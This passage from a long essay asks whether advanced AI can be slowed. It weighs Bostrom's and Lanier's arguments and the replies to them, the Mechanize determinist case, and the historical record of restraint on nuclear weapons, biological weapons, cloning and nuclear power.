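*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) proposed a broader principle, differential technological development. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom doubted that anyone could keep a feasible and commercially valuable technology from ever being developed. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies arrived and in what order, and that they should try to delay the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for instance, that would mean faster work on vaccines and slower work on weapons.

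The first half of the principle restores the restraint that Yudkowsky had left out, since it calls for holding some technologies back. On this view, a delay can be useful even if it is certain to end, provided that something protective arrives in the meantime. But the principle does not specify which technologies to delay and which to speed up. In 2001 Yudkowsky would have chosen to speed up AI, as protection against nanotechnology. Someone who fears AI most could cite the same principle for delaying it.

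Bostrom's other idea is closer to the inevitability claim. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes it as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. Bostrom published it in 2009 and repeated it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the condition is that those efforts do not "effectively cease".

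The conjecture gives no dates, so it is consistent with a capability arriving next year or after a thousand years of restraint. Yudkowsky had held a similar view of AI in his plan, writing that if intelligence survived in the solar system, someone would build an AI given enough time. He wanted to hurry because he feared nanotechnology, not because of this view. In 1999 he wrote that, from an altruistic perspective, he did not care whether the Singularity came "now or in ten thousand years".

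The condition about continued effort matters even more. The conjecture assumes that people keep developing AI, so nobody can use it to prove that they will never stop. A believer in inevitability could reply that Bostrom means effort in general, so a ban on one technology would not count as long as science and engineering carried on elsewhere. The conjecture would then imply that a capability will arrive as a by-product of other work even if nobody is allowed to work towards it, which is believable for only some capabilities. Better phones and games consoles could one day put enough computing power for a superhuman AI on an ordinary desk, but they will never produce a Moon base. The leading AI systems of 2026 are more like the Moon base, since they take billions of dollars and deliberate work by large teams. That will gradually change if computing keeps getting cheaper.

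## Jaron Lanier's critique of "cybernetic totalism"

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected superhuman AI to become easier to build as computers got faster. Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who had coined the term "virtual reality", thought that bad software would prevent this. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accused many of his friends and colleagues of holding a dogma about computers, and he objected especially to their belief that history had a fixed destination. The essay appeared on the website Edge in September, and *Wired* printed a version in December titled "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines" (Emergent Epistemology Salon, *Cybernetic Totalism*, 2008).

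Lanier called the dogma "cybernetic totalism". Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s, studies systems that steer themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. Lanier thought cybernetics was a great metaphor, but he attacked people who would accept no other.

### The six beliefs

In plain words, a cybernetic totalist believes that:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand everything.
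2. A person is nothing more than such a pattern.
3. Inner experience does not exist, or does not matter.
4. Darwinian evolution, or something like it, explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will make computer systems better in quality as well as faster and bigger.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, so that people can rewrite living things and matter like software. Computers will soon overwhelm human beings, perhaps in about 2020, and after that being human will be impossible or very different.

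Lanier thought people had to accept the other five beliefs before they could accept the sixth. If a person is a pattern of information and inner experience does not matter, then a computer can in principle do and be everything that a person can. But somebody still has to write the program, and Lanier saw no evidence that people could. Believers therefore needed software that would write itself. They looked to evolution for a method, since it had produced intelligence without a programmer, and used Moore's law to predict when such software would arrive.

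This fairly describes how many enthusiasts reasoned, but the prediction doesn't require all of the beliefs. A machine with no inner experience could still design weapons or better computers, so someone who rejects the third belief can expect the same upheaval. The prediction does depend on something like the fifth belief, because a forecast of faster hardware can predict when superhuman AI will arrive only if software keeps up.

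### Why he expected software to hold AI back

Lanier accepted that a computer a million times faster than his own might be a cheap consumer product in about 30 years, and thought it reasonable to wonder whether such a machine could do what a brain does. But software had not improved at anything like that rate. In the 1970s he had hated the operating system Unix, and in 2000 investors were excited about Linux, which he considered the same thing under a new name.

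Lanier called software "brittle", meaning that it breaks before it bends. One small mistake can stop a whole program. As programs grow, they fill up with old code that is hard to replace, and parts written for different purposes clash in small ways. Programmers make this worse by not planning for whoever works on the code next, because planning takes time and faster chips push companies to release new versions sooner.

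The work some tasks require also grows faster than computer speed. If speed doubles every 18 months, computers become about 100 times as fast in ten years. Suppose the data also grows a hundredfold, and a job on the old data took the old computer one hour.

| How the work grows with n, the number of items | Time on the new computer |
|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 1 hour |
| n × log n, starting from a million items | 1 hour 20 minutes |
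| n^1.5 | 10 hours |
| n² | 100 hours |

Lanier had seen something like this on his own laptops. Indexing his files took about an hour in 1990 and all night in 2000, although he blamed this partly on disk capacity growing faster than read speed.

His last reason was that the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change much. Germs adapt to a new drug within years but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore doubted colleagues who imagined that a neural network running on Linux would eventually grow large enough through Moore's law to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system.

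### The replies on software

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, said Lanier had "engineer's pessimism", which comes from being too close to current difficulties. He pointed out that complex software already helped to land aircraft with very few breakdowns. If programs felt slow, he argued, it was because users had used each gain in speed for new features, and he invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer.

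Kurzweil also cited speech-recognition software, which cost $5,000 in 1985 with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and $50 in 2001 with a vocabulary of 100,000. Multiplying the two improvements gives a factor of 10,000 in 16 years, or a doubling about every 1.2 years, but much of that gain came from faster chips. He estimated from his own teams that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while computing per dollar doubled every year. At those rates, 30 years would make programmers 32 times as productive and computing a billion times cheaper. Kurzweil thus nearly concedes Lanier's point about software that people write by hand.

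Kurzweil's better answer was that people would not have to write most of the software. He worked on pattern recognition, where programmers set up a neural network or a similar method and let it organise itself, often with results they could not have predicted. He compared this to the growth of a brain, in which a short set of instructions produces something very complex without anyone specifying each part. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, yet it produces a brain whose connections would take a million times as much information to describe.

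Edge's discussion group, the Reality Club, had already produced a similar reply. McCarty (2000), in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, quotes the historian of technology George Dyson, who recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had studied how to build reliable organisms from unreliable parts. Dyson thought that "lousy code" would bring the digital world to life because it pushes programmers towards the fault-tolerant methods that molecular biology uses. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006), the programmer Eric Raymond attacked Lanier's contrast between brittle software and robust biology, noting how badly a single mutation can disrupt a fruit fly.

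By then Lanier had proposed a remedy for brittle software. Lanier (2003), in *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality*, argued that programs are brittle because their parts exchange messages in an exact code, where any error can be fatal. He wanted the parts to recognise patterns in one another instead. Such a system would guess what it was about to see, use feedback to improve its guesses, and tolerate constant small errors. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development*, he said that without some change of this kind, nobody would write programs of more than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became.

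The interview's prediction was wrong, since the core of Linux, a system Lanier strongly disliked, had grown to about 40 million lines by 2025. His larger prediction, that bad software would keep computers from becoming superb engineers, has also failed. AI models now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and have proved famous open conjectures. AI developed roughly as in Lanier's example of wishful thinking, a neural network running on Linux.

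Kurzweil was right about self-organising methods, since the code that defines a large AI model is fairly short and training supplies the complexity. He was less accurate about where those methods would come from. He expected detailed models of brain regions to contribute a great deal, but they have contributed little to today's AI.

Lanier had allowed that unforeseen intellectual achievements might change things, and his 2003 description of a program that guesses and predicts fits today's AI much better than it fit the software of the time. But he was wrong to assume he could predict the next fifty years of software from the disappointing last fifty. Kurzweil's critics accuse Kurzweil of making the same mistake with hardware. Lanier's complaint that software is brittle is still fair for ordinary programs. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about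 8.5 million Windows computers.

### Trends and what people do with them

In November 2000, Lanier and Kurzweil both spoke at an event in Atlanta, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. Lanier responded in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit his curves. He noted that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the then-recent failures on Mars to show that space exploration was bound to decline. He also imagined a dinosaur forecaster, the "Kurzweilosaurus", who extrapolates from dinosaurs' increasing size to predict descendants big enough to touch the moon.

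Kurzweil replied that larger size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing always helps its users. That is a good reason to expect a trend in computing to last longer than a trend toward larger dinosaurs. But when he explained why transport was no longer improving as quickly, he said better communication had met much of the need for travel. On this account, how fast a technology improves depends on demand, as it does for chips.

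A better example of Lanier's is a 1966 *Time* magazine forecast that by 2000 automation would leave no American needing to work for a living, and that everyone would receive a comfortable income by post. Lanier noted that technology and productivity did keep growing exponentially, but the forecast still failed. His possible reasons include public rejection of nuclear energy, growing inequality, and laws and habits based on the assumption that people ought to work. The example counts against predicting social outcomes directly from computing power, but it does not show that people could have stopped the exponential growth itself.

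### Programs as a theory of people

Lanier's philosophical complaint was that his colleagues mistook a useful way of looking at people for the complete truth about them. Describing a person as a gene's way of copying itself, or as a computer, can be informative. But he thought the theory of computation did not fully describe even computers, because real ones break for reasons that people cannot always analyse. He also doubted that a Martian could tell a Macintosh from a space heater without knowing the culture that uses it.

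Lanier was especially unhappy that the theory left out experience. He recalls that in their debates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett would say that experience was an illusion the brain creates in modelling itself, and Lanier would answer that an illusion is also an experience. Lanier concluded that deciding which beings deserve empathy is partly a matter of faith, and he did not include computers among them.

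The roboticist Rodney Brooks called Lanier "a closet Searlean" in a reply that Kurzweil quotes. The philosopher John Searle had argued that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding, and Brooks thought Lanier was simply assuming this. A reader on MetaFilter (2000) complained that Lanier answered Brooks by repeating a caricature of Brooks's position. Kurzweil was more sympathetic and agreed that no instrument can detect experience, but he asked whether Lanier would rule out experience in a computer that accurately imitated a cluster of human neurons.

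As of 2026, nobody has settled whether computers can have experiences, and progress in AI does not settle it. The question does little to undermine the accelerating-returns forecast, because a computer can prove a theorem whether or not it experiences anything. But it matters for deciding what to hope for. Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and was content for them to take over. If these machines have no inner life, nobody would be left to enjoy the world once they had replaced people.

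A machine passes Alan Turing's test if a judge who exchanges messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Lanier said that a machine might also pass because the person had become stupider. Americans, for instance, borrowed money they did not need so that a crude credit-scoring program would approve of them. His warning is useful for chatbots, because users may easily overestimate a chatbot's understanding. But it does not apply to results that do not depend on a judge's impression, such as a proof that another program has checked line by line.

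### What Lanier feared more

Lanier worried more about the gap between the very rich and everyone else than about runaway machines. Computers were letting people make fortunes in months instead of decades, so people good at getting rich could get much further ahead in one lifetime. He thought that within 20 or 30 years they might be able to buy cleverer children and perhaps something close to immortality, and become practically a different species.

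Bad software was part of this fear. Even if biologists could alter DNA at will, designing and testing each change would take enormous, unreliable programs, so the best treatments would be expensive. Lanier thought high prices would also have benefits. They would keep engineered plagues, one of the dangers in Joy's article, out of most people's reach, and they would limit the number of immortals, since the planet had room for a few but not for billions.

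Kurzweil replied that the price of every such technology soon falls to almost nothing. If he is right, and AI also makes software cheap, then, as Lanier himself said in the essay, cheap tools for prolonging life would come with cheap tools for making plagues, which is what Joy feared. The failure of Lanier's software prediction therefore removes a protection he was counting on. His concern about inequality does not depend on bad software, since the owners of a very powerful technology could grow much richer than everyone else even if using it cost almost nothing.

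### Responsibility and self-fulfilling belief

Lanier agreed with the people he criticised that technology would soon bring huge and sudden changes, but he held that "individual people who do specific things" would be responsible for whatever happened. He wrote that treating technology as if it were autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy".

Lanier's examples suggest how engineers' expectations about technology could shape the software they write. An engineer who expects Moore's law to deliver software that repairs itself has less reason to write good software now. If he also believes that computers are becoming minds, he will write programs that guess what the user wants, like the features of Microsoft Word that changed people's typing and that, in Lanier's experience, no Microsoft engineer could completely switch off. Users then adapt to the program's mistakes, which makes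 it look cleverer than it is. This reinforces the engineer's belief and makes his design decision look like a fact about technology.

These are anecdotes, as Kurzweil complained, and companies release bad software for other reasons, including the rush to market that Lanier describes. Dan Fabulich called the essay "fantastically good" on the Extropian list and accepted most of the six beliefs with some qualifications. But he pointed out that Google also guesses what people want, and that they love it. The chip industry, where firms plan around a shared expectation of progress, is better evidence that a belief about technology can help make itself true.

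Other members of the list were less impressed. Alambar (2000), in *Cybernetic Totalism?*, called the essay a "hit piece" and asked whether anyone was writing a rebuttal. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, agreed with part of it. He said a lot of the writing about the Singularity, including some of his own, was badly thought out, and that combining powerful technology with a belief in "manifest destiny" could be dangerous. But he rejected the argument from flawed software, because engineers in every field work with imperfect tools and allow for mistakes with backups and checks. He wanted the movement to improve its thinking, perhaps by writing another half of a manifesto. Bryan Moss found the essay confused but thought Lanier was right to question AI as a goal. Moss wrote that humanity's children, biological or otherwise, are not inevitable, and that people would soon be able to choose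 what to preserve of themselves.

Dennett found the essay ambiguous about whether Lanier thought the totalists' dream was impossible or feared it might come true. He suggested that the best reading was that the totalists were wrong but might create something evil while trying. But Jacques Du Pasquier also quotes him telling Lanier to "grow up and do some real criticism". Harvey Blume, reviewing the essay in The American Prospect, thought that most respondents had argued about practical matters and ignored Lanier's main objection, which was to any theory that claims to explain everything.

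The ambiguity matters because Lanier's confidence that software would stay bad weakened his case for responsibility. He described three outcomes for a world full of tiny robots, and humans stayed in control in all of them. The robots might run old software, evolve as slowly as natural organisms, or do new things while depending on people. He left out robots that do new things without people because he thought nobody could write the software, so an engineer who believed him had little reason to worry about building them. Now that this reassurance is gone, what engineers decide to build matters more.

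Lanier's argument about responsibility does not refute the claim that "someone else will" build superhuman AI, because two developers who choose freely and know exactly what they are doing may still race. But the argument does limit what the claim can excuse. If a company builds a dangerous system two years before its nearest rival would have, the claim does not excuse it for bringing the danger forward, or for its own decisions about how thoroughly to test the system and who may use it.

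Kurzweil accepted some of Lanier's critique. He wrote that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable and that "our destiny is in our hands", though he counted technology as part of "our hands". But he made an exception for the exponential pace of evolution, including that of technology, which he expected to continue. This is a large exception for anyone considering restraint, because it lets people decide how to use each technology but not whether to slow it down.

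Lanier went too far when he wrote that machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility are the same thing. AI agents now work for hours and take steps that nobody chose or foresaw. People are still responsible for running these agents and for what they allow the agents to do, but an engineer cannot predict how an agent will behave from knowing who is responsible for it.

### Lanier since 2023

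Lanier, who works at Microsoft, has kept his view of AI as the technology has changed. In "There Is No A.I.", a *New Yorker* essay from April 2023, he argued that people should think of AI as a tool rather than a creature. He argued that a large language model is best seen as a new way for people to collaborate, since it combines what huge numbers of them have written. He accepted that people could cause human extinction by designing or running the technology badly, and thought that treating it as a mythical being made this more likely. A month earlier, he had told the *Guardian* that he was less afraid of AI destroying people than of it driving them insane by making them unable to understand one another.

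Lanier no longer counts on the poor quality of software to keep people safe. His main proposal is "data dignity", under which a system would identify the people whose work most influenced a particular answer, so that they could get credit and perhaps payment. This would make human contributions visible again and give people a reason to supply good new material. The proposal is technically hard to carry out because training blends the influence of an enormous number of texts, and researchers can only roughly estimate the effect of any one of them. A simpler first step would be for companies to disclose what they train their models on, but most of the leading ones have chosen not to do so in any detail.

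## What the record of slowed and abandoned technologies shows

Since 2022, several researchers have looked for cases in which people could have had a useful technology but went without it, and they have found many. Such cases should be rare if every useful technology gets built regardless of what anyone decides. The cases vary widely in how much people wanted the technology and how long the restraint lasted.

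### Collections of cases

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed technologies that she guessed were economically valuable but that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, human cloning and a lot of medical research. For instance, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria were killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also noticed that countries with different cultures often adopted similar precautions.

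Some valuable technologies arrived late even though nobody was trying to slow them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but according to Grace, nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Penicillin was eventually developed, so this is an example of delay rather than abandonment, but it suggests that demand influences inventors much less than people tend to assume.

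Grace's list is mostly a set of informed guesses. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* goes into more depth on cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others or ethical objections. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied the cases of nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers.

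AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could stop global warming for $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and that by mid-century it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year to the world. Yet opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has held up even the research. For a single large country, though, the estimated benefit starts at tens of billions of dollars a year, and much of it is decades away, so the temptation is far smaller than the world total suggests. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa calls uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

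The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled a longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radioactive "death dust", even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. A Soviet committee cancelled an early version of the internet. Maas distinguishes between governments that stopped because of risk or treaty commitments and those that stopped because of cost or bureaucratic infighting. An atomic aeroplane, for example, would have been too expensive to fly, so its abandonment is weak evidence about whether people can resist a technology that works.

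None of these lists can show how often restraint succeeds, because the researchers were looking for successes. Kurzweil's choice of computing, a technology that grew smoothly, has the same weakness. Maas suspects that the true number of cases is higher, since technologies that nobody built leave few records. The essay collection *Technologies in Decline* argues that scholars have studied the rise of technologies more than their decline. Still, a few sound cases are enough to refute the claim that useful technologies *always* get built.

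*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) applies a more systematic method to AI itself. The study searched a public repository of AI incidents for responses such as "scrapped" or "withdrawal", excluded systems that their owners later reinstated, and recorded why and at what stage each of the rest ended. It also surveyed people who work on AI. Developers often abandoned systems for reasons unrelated to ethics. But abandoning one product is a much smaller step than abandoning a technology, because a competitor can still build something similar.

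### Nuclear weapons

In 1963, US President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might acquire nuclear weapons (History News Network). In 2026, nine countries have them, with a total of about 12,187 warheads (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

It is a little unfair to call Kennedy's figure a failed forecast. As a lecture from Nuclear Policy 101 (2020) points out, he was warning of what would happen unless governments acted, and they did, with a partial test ban in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. But *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts that were intended as predictions, made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War, and found that most also overestimated the spread of the bomb.

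Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Ten countries built a bomb, so around 70 per cent stopped short. One of the ten, South Africa, made six bombs and then dismantled them. The 70 per cent figure overstates the restraint, since some governments only considered a programme, though others, such as Sweden, got a long way. American pressure stopped several allies, and a promise of American protection gave them less need for a bomb of their own. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg argues that political pressure mattered more than law. He adds that governments could not keep the basic science secret but could restrict the materials and equipment.

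Governments have had mixed success in catching violators, and catching them helps only if somebody is able and willing to make them stop. A senior engineer at Taiwan's nuclear institute secretly informed the CIA about the country's nuclear weapons programme, and when he left for America in 1988, the United States made Taiwan shut it down. International inspectors visited Iraq regularly through the 1980s but missed a large secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991. In North Korea, inspectors found discrepancies in the government's declarations about its plutonium in 1992, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

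Sixty years of effort have therefore kept the number of nuclear states small, as den Otter said in his 1999 argument with Yudkowsky. That effort did not prevent the bomb's invention, and the five countries that had the bomb before the treaty still do. The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls the effort relatively successful so far, but examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that might get the bomb next.

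### Biological weapons

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972. Within about two years, the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that became the centre of the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, preparing anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

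The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for most of twenty years. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the truth, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. An accident and a defector exposed the violation. The Biological Weapons Convention contributed almost nothing, because it had no inspectors, and it still has none today.

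The American decision to give up biological weapons is the best historical example for anyone who believes that a rival will carry on regardless, because the Soviet Union did so on an enormous scale. But the "someone else will" argument also holds that stopping is pointless or harmful for the party that stops, and this case supports that claim much less. The United States lost little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs act slowly and can infect the side that uses them. If it had kept its programme going, there would have been two huge stocks of anthrax instead of one, and twice as many laboratories that could have leaked.

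The taboo against biological weapons has held better than one might expect, given that the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. No government openly says it has such weapons, and few armies seem to want them. But the US government says Russia and North Korea still have offensive programmes, and outsiders cannot easily check.

### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Many countries soon banned the cloning of human babies, and 29 years later nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned girl in 2002 but never offered evidence. Scientists in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology alone does not explain the lack of a confirmed human clone.

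Hardly anyone wanted a cloned baby, and Sandberg thinks the ban on human cloning succeeded simply for that reason. Heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, is a harder test of restraint because many parents would pay to protect a child from disease, and some would pay for changes beyond that. Grace points out that it could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it, even though they have no explicit agreement not to.

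One scientist, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui, did break ranks. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to resist HIV. A reporter had found his trial in a public Chinese registry and published the story just before He was ready to reveal it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which counts against the assumption that China will always press ahead where the West hesitates.

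It is unclear how anyone would have caught a scientist who wanted to stay unknown, because an edited child looks like any other and a small clinic has all the equipment needed. Researchers hold back mostly because they want to publish, get grants and keep their licences. This restraint can weaken quickly if opinion changes, and by 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

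### Nuclear power

Electricity companies and governments wanted nuclear power, and it worked by the 1960s. Brown and Duguid used the American industry's failure to meet its own forecasts as their main example against Joy. AI Impacts adds an international comparison and explains how opposition affected costs.

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* dates resistance to nuclear power from 1964, when a Californian utility abandoned a planned reactor at Bodega Bay. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its plants in 2011, after Fukushima. AI Impacts estimates that such decisions cost between $1 billion and $10 billion a year and cause between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths a year, because other ways of making electricity pollute the air. France kept building reactors and came to get most of its electricity from them.

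Until about 1970, the cost of nuclear power fell in line with Wright's law. Then regulation and protest raised the cost of building reactors in America, by a factor of ten on AI Impacts' estimate. Companies built fewer plants and tried fewer new designs, so they learned less, and their reactors stayed expensive. Restraint of this kind reinforces itself, because using a technology less slows its improvement, which gives people less reason to use it.

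How much of this was deliberate is debatable. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast, cheap gas became available, and some builders managed their projects badly. Enforcement needed little monitoring, because nobody can build a power station in secret. The slowdown has lasted about half a century, but it may be ending. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner had shut down five years earlier, mostly because data centres need so much electricity.

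### The case from simultaneous invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) know about cloning and nuclear power and still think the inevitability claim is roughly right. They founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all jobs and sells AI developers simulated work for training their systems. They end their essay, *The future of AI is already written*, by inviting software engineers to apply for a job and help "accelerate the inevitable". The company gains if readers believe the argument, which is a reason to check it carefully, but the essay is also the best modern statement of the determinist case.

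They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. In their view, physics and economic incentives fix which technologies people will develop and in roughly what order. Their main evidence, like Heilbroner's in 1967, is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones "requiring special explanation". Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* has a longer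 list, including five inventors of the electric telegraph.

The essay's AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip maker NVIDIA that enough computing power to train such a model first became available in about 2020, so OpenAI used it within about two years.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, people would still have had telephones in the 1870s. But nobody was trying to stop Bell, Gray, Hall or Héroult, so their work is not evidence about what happens when a rule restrains every inventor at once. Suppose five teams are working independently on a machine and each has a 50 per cent chance of building it within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97 per cent. That falls only to 94 per cent if one team gives up, but to 23 per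 cent if a law cuts every team's chance to 5 per cent.

It is also easy to overlook discoveries that several people could have made at the same time but nobody made for a long time. Maas's list includes the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years.

Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs, who had lived apart from the Old World for more than 10,000 years but, like the Spanish, had irrigation, currency, bureaucracy and professional armies. *Technocalvinism*, a reply by Luke Drago, an entrepreneur whose company promotes AI that assists workers, offers the wheel as a counterexample. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts, though Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow.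 Societies with "roughly the same technologies" can also have very different fates. The Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and when they met the Aztecs, these differences mattered at least as much as the similarities.

### Explaining the exceptions

The essay says people have been able to forgo nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job almost as cheaply. It says they have been able to forgo cloning because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone much of an advantage, and only one generation has passed so far. It argues that people cannot forgo a technology with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Its main example is nuclear weapons, and it adds that Catholic kings failed to control the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the American government failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s.

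Drago objects that this claim is much narrower than the one about the stream, and that nobody could prove it wrong, because an advantage counts as decisive exactly when people build the technology. The objection is fair as long as people judge the advantage after they know the outcome. Rating the advantages beforehand could make the claim testable, but the essay does not do this.

Nuclear weapons support the narrower claim if it means that somebody will build a decisive technology, but count against it if it means that everyone who can will do so. Germany, Japan and South Korea have had the industry to make a bomb for decades and are near countries that have one. A determinist might reply that an American security guarantee serves as a substitute for a bomb. It probably does, but governments can create such substitutes by making promises to each other, so whether a technology has a substitute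 doesn't depend only on the technology. Drago makes a similar point about solar and wind power, which governments subsidised for years until they could compete with coal.

The essay's evidence has a larger gap. In each failed attempt at control it cites, the technology already existed and people were trying to limit its spread. Nobody made a serious international effort to prevent the first atomic bomb; the United States built it as fast as it could during a war. So neither the determinists nor their critics have an example of governments agreeing to prevent a decisive technology, whether they failed or succeeded, and AI would be close to a first attempt.

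Both sides agree that delay may be possible. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they dismiss the option because they expect full automation to be wonderful, a view they cover in two paragraphs. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by someone who also believes that technology largely shapes society, extends the stream metaphor by pointing out that water can stay frozen in a glacier for a very long time. It also compares AI to the end of the British Empire, which was bound to happen but was peaceful in Canada and involved hundreds of thousands of deaths in India. And if a few engineers can bring automation forward by joining Mechanize, then at least its timing depends on people's choices.

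Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a different objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He argues that humanity is not very good at acting as a single agent but may be getting better, while the essay assumes that it cannot. The record gives this some support, since no world body existed to inspect laboratories before the 1950s, though the biological weapons treaty shows how slowly such oversight improves.

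### The conditions and how AI compares

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, few people want the technology, and there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply out of sight, incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. None of the bans Sandberg examined was completely effective. The table adds conditions from AI Impacts and the four cases.

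| Condition | Where it helped | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large, visible facilities | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | Largely met for training the biggest models, but not for copying or running finished ones |
| Few parties able to build it | Nuclear weapons | Partly met, because advanced chips are scarce and expensive |
| Weak demand, or a good substitute | Cloning, biological weapons, nuclear power | Not met for AI in general |
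| Gains that the builder cannot easily keep | Geoengineering, vaccine trials | Not met |
| Restrictions before an industry grows up | Cloning, geoengineering | Too late for current methods |
| Wide agreement about the danger | Gene editing, nuclear power in some countries | Partly met, as experts disagree widely |
| A few violations are tolerable | Nuclear and biological weapons | Met for many harms, but perhaps not for a superhuman AI |

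AI meets the visibility condition for restraint better than it meets the others, which is why *The Closing Window* and similar proposals start with chips. But outsiders can learn less from seeing a data centre than from seeing a reactor. AI Impacts notes that they may find it hard to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine.

The biggest difference between AI and the technologies that were successfully slowed or abandoned is demand. In 2023, Korzekwa wrote that the sums at stake in geoengineering and vaccines were large compared with annual funding for AI, then about $100 billion. Alphabet alone planned to spend nearly twice that on capital projects in 2026. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a study of past protest movements, argues that no earlier restrictions were opposed by companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying,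 and that politicians see AI as more like the railways than like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. AI companies have spent far less than that on lobbying so far, but they could afford to spend that much.

Grace's answer to this applies only to the most dangerous systems. A machine that would probably kill its developers is worth nothing to them, so they have no economic incentive to build it. They might still build it by accident or because they underestimate the danger. Restraint would then depend more on persuading developers of the risk than on making them give up something they want. Persuading them is hard because a system that will become dangerous may be very profitable until it does.

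The historical record is least reassuring on the last condition in the table. About 70 per cent of the states that considered nuclear weapons did not build them, and the world has so far survived the others doing so. If five countries could build a superhuman AI and each independently had the same 70 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is 17 per cent. Real governments watch each other, so their decisions would not be independent, and a joint agreement could do much better or collapse all at once. But a ban on superhuman AI might have to be far stricter than the one on nuclear weapons to be of any use, unless its purpose was only to gain time.

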